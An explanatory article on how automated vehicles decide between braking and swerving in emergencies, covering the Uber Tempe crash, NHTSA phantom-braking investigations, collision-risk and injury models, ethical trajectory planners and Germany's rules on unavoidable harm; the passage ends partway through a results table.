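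The SUV was doing 43 mph when the suppression started. Stopping in time would have required braking at roughly 8 m/s², slightly more than Uber's limit but less than the 9 m/s² that police found the SUV could reach on that road. During the one-second wait, the SUV covered about 19 of the remaining 22 m. After that, the rule against braking just to soften an impact hardly mattered, since the jerk limit would have allowed almost no loss of speed in the 0.2 seconds left.

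The jerk limit would have been a problem even without the wait. If the system had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its limits, the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These rough figures leave out brake lag.

The SUV also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched it off during automated driving, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, because the slower SUV gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact was below 10 mph.

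Action suppression relied on the operator to watch the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lack of oversight.

Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. It also changed the software to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms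 on faster roads.

Losing an object's history can delay braking in other situations too. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway driving simulations in which the car ahead disappeared from the sensor data for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. The vehicle crashed in 27.3% of runs.

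### Braking too hard or for nothing

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In the roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB's count doesn't show how many of these followed needless braking. Later NHTSA investigations provide more direct evidence.

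Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two such crashes within a week in April 2024. As Zoox describes them, a motorcyclist in Las Vegas was accelerating to overtake when the Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. Both motorcycles hit the back of the Zoox vehicle.

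NHTSA opened an investigation that May and closed it on March 31, 2025, after Zoox had updated its software and recalled 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox had argued that the behavior was not a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences minor. It also said neither problem had recurred since April 2024.

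An earlier investigation of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ended in a similar way in August 2024. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts 7,632 hard-braking events and finds that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The 7,632 events include justified braking, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them.

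Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which covers 1,194 vehicles, traces the unexpected braking to three causes: the software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors were less precise at such short range, or the software reacted wrongly to something ahead. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but it filed the recall to close the case.

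Needless braking ("phantom braking" to drivers) caused less harm in Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Complaints and company records covered about 25,900 cars, which typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) found no collisions, and the agency closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action. Drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. A robotaxi has no driver to do that, so the Tesla result doesn't show that a robotaxi's false alarms would be equally harmless.

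These cases suggest that $C_{\text{false}}$ depends heavily on who is behind the vehicle. A needless stop is mostly an annoyance on an empty road, but it can injure a motorcyclist who is following closely. A vehicle that monitors the road behind it could use a higher threshold for braking when someone is close, though it would still have to brake for a probable pedestrian.

### Braking earlier and more gently

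An automated vehicle has no driver to wait for, so the main remaining reason to brake late is to avoid abrupt stops for false alarms. But in *Vision Zero* (2019), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, whose company Mobileye makes driver-assistance systems, argue that late braking is itself part of the problem. Driver-assistance systems brake so abruptly that engineers tune them to produce hardly any false alarms, which makes them miss more real hazards.

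Waiting until the time to collision is short also allows a car to follow dangerously closely. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s. A system that acts only when the time to collision falls to two seconds would do nothing until the gap was 2 cm.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a system that starts braking when the gap is no longer large enough for the car to stop safely if the one ahead suddenly brakes. The system limits how quickly the braking force increases, so a false alarm doesn't throw the occupants forward or surprise the driver behind. Engineers can therefore let it react to weaker evidence. The researchers estimate that it would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The estimate assumes that failures such as missed detections would affect less than 1% of dangerous situations, and they did not test it on the road.

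An automated vehicle can also brake gently while it checks a suspected hazard. In the example with the obstacle 16 m ahead, braking at 3 m/s² during the wait has a large effect:

| Wait before full braking | Impact speed if the vehicle coasts at constant speed | Impact speed if it brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 15 km/h | No impact |
| 0.5 s | 34 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 52 km/h | 37 km/h |

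If the vehicle brakes gently for half a second before the hazard turns out to be false, it slows by only about 5 km/h, compared with 14 km/h under full braking. Gentle braking therefore has a much smaller $C_{\text{false}}$, so the vehicle can start it at a much lower probability that the hazard is real.

Jerk-limited braking can't replace hard braking when a hazard appears late. With the obstacle 16 m away and a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h even if it started braking at once. The vehicle therefore has to drop the limit once the evidence of a hazard is strong.

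Light braking also becomes more disruptive the longer a false object persists. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures detection errors by the braking or steering they would require. In one recorded scene, a false object required only 1.46 m/s² of braking, but it lasted for 24 frames and got the worst disruption score of the three false detections examined. So a vehicle that starts braking on weak evidence also needs a rule for when to stop braking.

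### Why a false swerve can cost more

A vehicle that brakes for a false alarm stays in its own lane, where drivers behind should expect that it might slow down. Drivers in the next lane don't leave room for a sudden swerve. NHTSA closed the Tesla investigation partly because the braking had not changed the cars' position in their lanes.

A swerve is harder to cancel than braking. Suppose a car swerves at 5 m/s² and the software detects the false alarm after half a second. The car has moved 0.6 m sideways and is still drifting at 2.5 m/s. Stopping that drift takes another half second and another 0.6 m. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, so it ends up about 0.35 m into the next lane. If it had braked, it could have released the brakes and carried on a little more slowly.

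The acceleration a maneuver requires is a poor guide to the harm it could do if the suspected hazard isn't real. In the same recorded scene, the detector missed a car ahead, and avoiding it would have taken at least 10 m/s² of braking but only about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. A gentle lane change was much easier by that measure, but changing lanes because of a false detection can still cause a collision with another car.

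A plan to pass another road user also depends on predicting what they will do. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), when the robotaxi was traveling at more than 40 mph and a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could overestimate how likely the car was to keep going. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time. An emergency swerve relies on the same kind of prediction and leaves even less time to correct it.

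A vehicle should have stronger evidence of a hazard before it swerves than before it brakes. If a missed hazard does 100 units of harm, a false brake 2 and a false swerve 25, the vehicle should brake when the probability of a hazard reaches about 2% but swerve only at 20%. These figures are invented, and the real harms depend on who is nearby. With figures like these, the vehicle would start to brake while the hazard was still doubtful, and swerve only if the hazard became more certain and the space beside the vehicle was clear. To swerve, it would have to ease off the brakes to free up grip for steering.

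## Weighing the risk of each option

To compare braking with swerving, a vehicle needs estimates of how likely the hazard is to be real and how much each maneuver could harm people nearby. Engineers assess the possible harm using collision risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. If a braking vehicle has a 20% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and the impact would have a 10% chance of seriously injuring her, the collision risk is 0.02, or a 2% chance of serious injury.

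For each path it is considering, the software predicts where other road users may be, estimates how likely each one is to overlap with the path, and multiplies that likelihood by the estimated harm from the impact.

### The probability of a collision

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path and a normal distribution, or bell curve, of possible positions around it. The collision probability is the share of that distribution in which the road user and the vehicle would overlap.

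Take a vehicle 1.8 m wide passing a pedestrian whose body is 0.5 m wide. They touch if their centers are less than 1.15 m apart sideways. Suppose the software predicts a distance of 1.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The collision probability is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.15 - 1.5}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(-0.7) \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If the vehicle passes half a meter farther away, the probability falls to 0.04. If it stays on the same path but the software halves the standard deviation, the probability falls to 0.08.

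A full calculation also has to include the length and heading of both road users. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cover each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, so that the car can calculate the overlap between vehicles quickly enough while driving. The circles extend slightly beyond the real vehicle, so the method overestimates the collision probability and never underestimates it, provided the prediction is right.

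### How much harm an impact would do

For a pedestrian, the harm depends mostly on impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted a curve to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for the sample, their formula for the probability of a serious or fatal injury reduces to

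$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.354 - 0.091v}}$$

with the impact speed $v$ in km/h. The probability is about 10% at 24 km/h and passes 50% a little below 50 km/h.

The curve shows how much a delay in braking raises the risk of serious injury. Suppose the obstacle in the earlier example, 16 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 54 km/h, is a pedestrian. Her chance of serious injury is about 5% if the vehicle waits 0.2 seconds before braking, 22% if it waits half a second and 59% if it waits a full second.

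These probabilities depend on the vehicle's height. Monfort and Mueller found that as impact speed rose from 24 to 56 km/h, a pedestrian's chance of serious injury rose from 9% to 52% when hit by a car of typical height, and from 11% to 91% when hit by a typical pickup. A robotaxi built on a tall vehicle therefore needs its own risk curve. The sample also left out children, so the curve doesn't apply to the nine-year-old in Santa Monica.

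Weight makes little difference to a pedestrian, because, as IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) points out, even a small car vastly outweighs a person. It matters much more between vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate how abruptly a collision changes the speed of road user A, who collides with B, as

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_{\text{rel}}}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2v_A v_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2}$$

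Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which the two come together, calculated from their speeds and the angle $\alpha$ between their directions of travel. The first formula divides that speed between them according to their masses, $m_A$ and $m_B$. When a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.6 km/h and the car's by only 1.4 km/h. Doubling the car's mass would increase the pedestrian's change in speed by less than 1 km/h.

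If two cars collide head-on at 30 km/h each and one weighs three times as much as the other, the lighter car's speed changes by 45 km/h and the heavier car's by 15. According to the European Commission, a difference of that size between cars is not exceptional.

Geisslinger and colleagues then convert the speed change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

$$H = \left(1 + e^{-z}\right)^{-1}, \qquad z = c_1\Delta v + c_{\text{area}} - c_0$$

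This is the same kind of curve as Monfort and Mueller's, with an extra term for the part of the vehicle that is hit. The researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. $H$ is the probability of a serious injury and does not account for property damage.

The risk of serious injury depends heavily on the type of road user. Autoliv, a supplier of airbags and seat belts, estimates based on its research that this risk reaches 10% at 25 km/h for a pedestrian hit by a car and at 55 km/h for car occupants in a head-on impact. A planner that only counted collisions would miss this difference.

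The harm from a collision also depends on which parts of the vehicles hit each other. Tolksdorf and colleagues assign a separate severity to each pair of circles, so a front hitting a door can count for more than a front hitting a rear bumper. Suppose a path has an 8% chance of a rear-end impact with a harm of 0.1 and a 2% chance of a door impact with a harm of 0.7. The rear-end impact adds 0.008 to the risk and the door impact adds 0.014, even though the door impact is a quarter as likely.

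### Crashes that follow the first decision

A maneuver that misses the pedestrian can still cause a crash with someone else. The risk of an option is therefore approximately a sum over all the collisions it could lead to:

$$R_{\text{option}} \approx \sum_k p_k H_k$$

Suppose either hard braking or swerving would avoid a pedestrian. Braking has a 30% chance of causing a rear-end collision with a harm of 0.02. Swerving has a 2% chance of sending the vehicle off the road into a tree, with a harm of 0.6. Multiplying probability by harm gives a risk of 0.006 for braking and 0.012 for swerving, so braking is better. A calculation that included only the pedestrian would rate both risks at zero.

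Traffic behind the vehicle can also affect which lane it chooses. *Decision Making on Mitigating a Possible Collision of an Autonomous Vehicle* (Gilbert, 2019) simulates a three-lane motorway where the vehicle will crash whichever lane it picks. For each lane, the model calculates the vehicle's impact with the car ahead and the impact that follows when the car behind hits it. The system picks the lane where the two impacts together are least severe, counting the harm to everyone involved.

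Losing control is more dangerous after a swerve than after braking, because a swerving vehicle keeps most of its speed. *Factors related to severe single-vehicle tree crashes*, an analysis of cars that left the road and hit a tree, found that each extra km/h of impact speed raised the odds of a fatal rather than a slight injury by 8.6%, so an extra 10 km/h more than doubles those odds.

### A choice between three options

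Suppose an empty automated vehicle has three options, each of which endangers one person. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Person at risk | Collision probability | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Swerve left | Oncoming motorcyclist | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Swerve right | Cyclist | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

A vehicle that minimizes risk swerves left. It would very probably miss the motorcyclist, whereas braking would almost certainly hit the pedestrian, though slowly.

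If the probability of hitting the motorcyclist is really 0.12, the risk of swerving left is 0.096, which makes it the worst option and swerving right the best. The ranking changes once the probability exceeds 0.094.

A small error in predicting the motorcyclist's position would turn the best option into the worst. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a collision probability of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of 0.82 m between the two vehicles, and 0.12 to a gap of 0.59 m. An error of less than 25 cm would therefore be enough to reverse the choice, as would a standard deviation of 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m, even if the prediction were right on average.

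A rule that minimizes the worst possible harm selects braking in both versions, because 0.10 is the lowest harm in the table. The rule doesn't use the probabilities, so errors in them can't change the result. But a vehicle following it would also brake if the chance of hitting the motorcyclist were one in a thousand, creating a 9% chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian to avoid a risk of less than 0.1% to the motorcyclist.

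### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that combines several such rules. It generates many candidate paths and calculates the risk to every road user on each one. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, then picks the path with the lowest penalty score from the highest level that contains any paths. It repeats this process at every time step.

Both the collision probability and the harm change along a path, but the planner needs a single number for each road user. It uses the highest risk at any moment:

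$$R(u) = \max_t \; p_t(u)\,H_t(u)$$

where $u$ is the path. Adding up the moments would count the same possible collision many times. If a path has a 5% chance of overlapping with a cyclist in each of ten successive time steps, treating the steps as independent would give a 40% chance of a collision. The true figure could be close to 5%, because a cyclist who is out of the way at one moment will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later.

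The maximum can also be too low. An unsteady cyclist is more likely to swerve into a vehicle that drives alongside for five seconds than into one that passes in half a second, but both paths can get the same value.

A path is fully valid only if its risk stays below a maximum acceptable level. For example, the vehicle stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky. The planner may exceed the limit only if it has no valid path left, and it then ignores comfort and progress and minimizes only risk. The paper doesn't set a value for the limit. According to Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), road-safety researchers often treat a 10% chance of serious injury as the maximum acceptable, but this is the chance of injury once a crash has happened. A planner's limit also includes the probability of the crash, so it would have to be far lower.

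The cost of risk combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk across all road users. Minimizing it gives the lowest total risk.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two road users. It penalizes paths that put far more risk on one person than on another.
- $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^\gamma$ is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, reduces its influence.
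- $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$ gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. The share $r_i$ runs from 0 for someone with no responsibility to just under 1.

The researchers give the responsibility term $J_R$ the same weight as the average risk $J_B$, so that endangering a responsible person never lowers the planner's cost. But the formula for $J_B$ divides by the number of road users and the formula for $J_R$ does not. With four road users, the planner could therefore lower the combined cost of these two terms by raising the risk to anyone with a responsibility share above 0.25. Dividing $J_R$ by the number of road users would fix this.

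The exponent $\gamma$ may look like a detail, but it can decide the outcome. With equal weights and no responsibility term, the costs in the three-option example are:

| $\gamma$ | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.840 | 0.375 | Brake |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.368 | 0.077 | Swerve right |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.075 | Swerve left |

Any of the three people could be the one at risk, depending on a number an engineer has to choose. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on such settings, and suggest they may differ between countries.

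The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish one that minimized only the automated vehicle's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put much less risk on other road users than the selfish planner did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists. The vehicle's own risk was about the same or slightly higher.

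The simulated crashes gave weaker support. The total harm to people outside the vehicle was similar for the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. The ethical planner was better at reducing the risk it calculated than the harm that followed. The other road users never reacted to the vehicle, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

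### Risk from the other road user's side

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm* takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. They conflict in the three-option example, where minimizing total risk requires swerving left but minimizing worst-case harm requires braking.

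Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, make a different criticism, that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated vehicle. When the vehicle cuts in front of a slower car from that car's blind spot, it may detect that there is enough room, but the slower car's driver doesn't know this and may react badly.

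Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair: one based on how uncertain the vehicle is about the other road user, and one based on how uncertain the other road user is likely to be about the vehicle. An "egoistic" version minimizes the first risk, an "altruistic" version the second, and a "collective" version their average.

The researchers ran these versions in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one left turn, the egoistic version went ahead of an approaching car, while the collective version waited for the car to pass.

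The altruistic version, which ignored the risk to its own passengers, produced the highest total risk. It put the vehicle in much more danger than the collective version did, without making everyone else consistently safer.

When the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict the vehicle well, the collective version accelerated and merged into a narrow gap. When they assumed more uncertainty, it slowed down and took a larger gap farther back.

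The researchers chose these levels of uncertainty themselves because good models of what other drivers expect don't exist yet. The percentages are changes in calculated risk rather than in injuries, and the scenarios are mostly ordinary turns and merges. The results show that a planner can trade its own risk for other people's, but not how well it would do this a second before a crash.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses similar risk values to train a driving model by trial and error. It keeps Geisslinger and colleagues' basic method of multiplying probability by harm and taking the maximum over time, but records the risk to the vehicle and the risk to the other road user separately. This makes it possible to see when a lower total comes entirely from shifting risk onto the other road user.

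### Whose risk should count

The simplest position is to minimize total harm, which would leave the fewest people injured if the estimates were right. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) applies this to a vehicle that can either stay on course and hit a rigid barrier or steer into pedestrians, braking in both cases. In one example, the vehicle is traveling at 72 km/h and is 10 m from impact, so it still hits at 62 km/h. The system predicts how far the front of the vehicle would crumple and how fast it would hit the pedestrians, converts both to a common scale of harm, and chooses the path with the lower value. The choice can change with the vehicle's speed and the number of occupants and pedestrians.

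Surveys seem to support this position. Pickering and Burnham cite one in which 75% of participants wanted the vehicle to take the path with the fewest deaths. But the result depends on the options people are given. In another study, participants could also choose to treat everyone equally. The data appear to show that 81.6% did so and 17.9% chose to save more lives, according to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, a review of a book by Paulo and Kirchmair on such dilemmas. The book claims instead that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives.

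A plan with a low total of harm or crashes can also distribute risk unfairly. Crumple zones and airbags protect people in cars, so a planner that minimizes total harm will tend to steer toward them and away from cyclists. If it minimizes the number of crashes instead, it may do the opposite. Hölzer warns that even if crashes fall, risk could shift from passengers to people outside the vehicle. Manufacturers have a reason to allow this because, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, passengers prefer vehicles that protect them whatever the consequences for others.

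Protecting the worst off, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, is a response to that problem. In traffic it usually favors pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer the most from an impact. But it can give a remote possibility more weight than a near certainty, as in the three-option example. Geisslinger and colleagues' exponent limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

In Geisslinger and colleagues' formula, equal treatment means equal amounts of risk. A maneuver that put a risk of 0.03 on each of the three people would have a perfect equality score, although its total risk of 0.09 is more than twice that of swerving left. A planner could also improve the equality score by raising the risk of the safest person, which helps nobody. Most participants in the survey that Hölzer discusses wanted a different kind of equality, in which the vehicle does not favor one group over another.

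Taking responsibility into account seems fair when someone has caused the danger by breaking a rule. It would also discourage people from stepping out in front of automated vehicles just because they know the vehicles will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues would calculate everywhere a road user could legally go and hold that road user responsible for a collision outside that area. They would also assign some responsibility to every motor vehicle for the danger its weight and speed create.

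The vehicle rarely knows enough to judge blame, though. Someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be escaping from an attacker, an example Geisslinger and colleagues discuss. The pedestrian killed in Tempe was crossing outside a crosswalk. A planner that gave less weight to people who do so would have made an already dangerous system worse.

Hölzer argues that the vehicle should brake and not swerve by default. Philosophers have debated for decades when it is permissible to redirect a danger from several people to one, but they have found no explanation that most of them accept. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, eventually concluded that a bystander should not turn the trolley. Hölzer suggests that engineers could likewise stop treating redirection as an option. A vehicle that stays in its lane is also easier for others to predict, and it does not have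 to rank potential victims.

In the three-option example, this default leaves the pedestrian with a risk of 0.09, while a swerve to the left would create a risk of only 0.04. If the probability for the left is really 0.12, braking is better than going left but still slightly worse than going right. Staying in lane is therefore easiest to defend when the estimates are poor or the space beside the vehicle is occupied, and hard to defend when the next lane is clearly empty, since a swerve would put nobody there at risk.

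### German rules on unavoidable harm

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such principles down. The government appointed lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives to its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), led by a former constitutional judge. The commission wrote 20 rules, several of which apply directly to emergencies.

The commission says vehicles should drive defensively enough that dilemmas don't arise. If they can't avoid harm, they must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The commission admits that this rule can go wrong, for example if the damaged property is a road tanker that spills its oil, but it preferred a workable rule to one that no vehicle could yet apply.

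The vehicle must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition, so its harm model can't use these traits even where they would make it more accurate. Monfort and Mueller's full formula includes age, and at 34 km/h it gives an average 70-year-old a 39% chance of serious injury and a 25-year-old 15%. A planner that used those figures to minimize harm would steer toward the younger person. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and gender for this reason.

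The commission also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, that is, sacrificing one person to save several. It relies partly on a 2006 judgment on Germany's Aviation Security Act, in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected killing innocent people to save others. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission reconciles the two by pointing out that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in a future crash. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer even though it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

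This argument works only if the benefits are equal. It would not justify a program that made car passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe, even if the program reduced total injuries. The rule against offsetting victims also forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved, which would seem to protect someone on the sidewalk. But the commission doesn't require passengers to give up their lives for others.

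The commission's members could not agree on what the vehicle should do when several people are in imminent danger and it can save only some of them. They found it reasonable to require the vehicle to minimize deaths, but called for more research. They also concluded that engineers cannot program genuine choices between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court decides this afterwards from the circumstances, and the commission saw no easy way to turn such judgments into rules written in advance.

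In 2021 Germany added rules on how driverless vehicles weigh these risks to its Road Traffic Act. A vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and when it cannot avoid endangering lives, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The act does not specify whether manufacturers should design the system to save the greater number of people.

It is unclear what these rules would require in the three-option example. The pedestrian is already in danger, while the motorcyclist and the cyclist are not. Swerving left could count as shifting danger onto an uninvolved person, or as the result of general programming that lowers everyone's risk over many emergencies.

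### Are such cases too rare or too uncertain to matter?

Engineers often object that real vehicles almost never face a choice between known victims. The German commission accepted that no vehicle could yet reliably predict the results of different crashes. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably recognize a person's age or gender, or always count the people in a group. A rule about saving five people rather than one is of little use to a vehicle that can't reliably count the people it detects.

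Researchers who study the ethics of risk reply that vehicles distribute risk all the time, and that the dilemma is only an extreme case. The IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, argues that the research should cover all situations on public roads, not just crashes. When a vehicle passes a cyclist, moving 30 cm to the left makes the cyclist safer and an oncoming driver slightly less safe. The software has to choose some distance, so it distributes risk even if its engineers never thought about ethics.

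Such small shifts in risk add up across a fleet, even if no single encounter looks like a dilemma. If one setting raises the chance of seriously injuring a cyclist by one in ten million each time a vehicle passes, a hundred million passes will cause about ten more serious injuries.

This is a good answer to the claim that the cases are too rare. It is less convincing on uncertainty, because the planner has to estimate the same probabilities and harms in ordinary driving. But a fleet passes cyclists often enough for engineers to check those estimates against what happens and correct them. A last-second choice between a pedestrian and a motorcyclist is so rare that engineers may never collect enough cases to learn whether an estimate of 0.05 should have been 0.12.

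An emergency planner can allow for this by calculating each risk over a range of plausible values. In the three-option example, if the chance of hitting the motorcyclist could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.12, the risk of swerving left runs from 0.016 to 0.096. The low end is far below the risk of braking and the high end is slightly above it, so either option could be the safer one. If the left lane were empty and the chance of a collision there were only 0 to 0.01, the risk of swerving left would be at most 0.008, and it would be the best option even if the other estimates were far off.

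## Choosing one maneuver from a list

The simplest planners hold a short list of maneuvers, such as braking, swerving left, swerving right, and braking first and then steering. Once the software has estimated the risk of each, the planner selects one and passes it to the brake and steering controllers. Engineers can write the selection rules by hand, have the planner score many sampled paths, or train a neural network to choose.

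### Fixed rules

A state machine keeps the vehicle in one of a few states, such as normal driving, braking or steering, and switches to another when a condition is met. If several conditions are met at once, priority rules determine which one it follows. The flowchart that compares the last point to brake with the last point to steer works similarly.

The framework by Chen and colleagues uses the distance to the obstacle and the motion of both vehicles to determine whether to carry on, warn the driver, brake or steer. It calculates the distance the vehicle needs when braking at 4 m/s² and at 7 m/s². If the distance to the obstacle is between those two values, the vehicle brakes. If it is below the shorter one, the vehicle steers if it can find a path, and otherwise brakes as hard as possible to soften the impact. For an oncoming car that crosses the centerline, the framework uses the time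 to collision instead, warning the driver at 3.3 seconds and steering at 2 seconds.

In one simulation, the vehicle is traveling at 90 km/h, 26 m behind a car traveling at 60 km/h, when that car brakes at 7 m/s². The rules require a gap of 42.3 m for braking, so the vehicle swerves and gets past the car. With a gap of 60 m, it would brake under the same rules.

Engineers can check rules like these by reading them, while errors in a neural network would be much harder to find. Only 24.7 m of the 42.3 m is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, and the rest covers brake delay and a safety margin. The published formula seems to contain a mistake. It sets the hardest possible braking to 7 m/s² or the grip limit, whichever is larger, so on ice it would assume 7 m/s² where the road might allow 1. The system could then choose to brake when the car couldn't stop in time. Using the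 smaller value would fix this.

### Scoring sampled paths

The risk-distributing planner by Geisslinger and colleagues is a sampling planner, which means it rates many candidate paths and picks one with a good score. Sampling planners vary the paths' end position, speed and duration. Their inputs are the vehicle's own motion, the road layout and the predicted positions of other road users.

The best maneuver may fall between two samples. In the street scene, the vehicle has to move about 1.3 m sideways to pass the pedestrian. Suppose the oncoming car leaves room for 1.6 m, and the planner samples sideways movements of 0, 1 and 2 m. The 1 m path is too close to the pedestrian, and the 2 m path hits the oncoming car. Moving 1.5 m would clear both, but the planner didn't sample that path, so it finds no safe swerve. Finer spacing would help, but halving the spacing of end positions, speeds and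 durations creates about eight times as many paths to check.

de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, compared a sampling planner with their own, which finds several routes around the obstacles and optimizes each one. They simulated a small robot driving at up to about 2 m/s along a corridor 6 m wide. With four pedestrians, the sampling planner avoided collisions in 77% of 200 runs, and with twelve it managed only 42%. Their own planner managed 100% and 93%. The two planners differ in more than the sampling, so the fixed set of paths may not account for the whole gap.

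### Learning which action to take

In reinforcement learning, a neural network is trained by trial and error in simulation, gradually becoming more likely to select actions that earn a higher reward. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network for emergencies. The network's input includes each road user's position, heading, speed and lane, as well as each vehicle's distance from up to six neighbors and its speed relative to them. It outputs one action from a fixed set.

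The researchers divided acceleration into 11 levels and steering into 13, which would give 143 combinations. To speed up training, they allowed steering only at zero acceleration. This leaves 11 + 13 − 1 = 23 actions, because both sets include the action of neither accelerating nor steering. The vehicle can therefore brake and then steer, but not do both at once.

A second, smaller network corrects the first, and its output counts for more when the estimated risk is high. The researchers compared this design with three standard learning methods in four simulated emergencies:

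| Emergency | Maneuver with an extra reward | Collisions, standard methods | Collisions, with safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | Swerving | 31.5–48% | 0% |
| Pedestrian steps out of a blind spot | Swerving | 6–32% | 1% |
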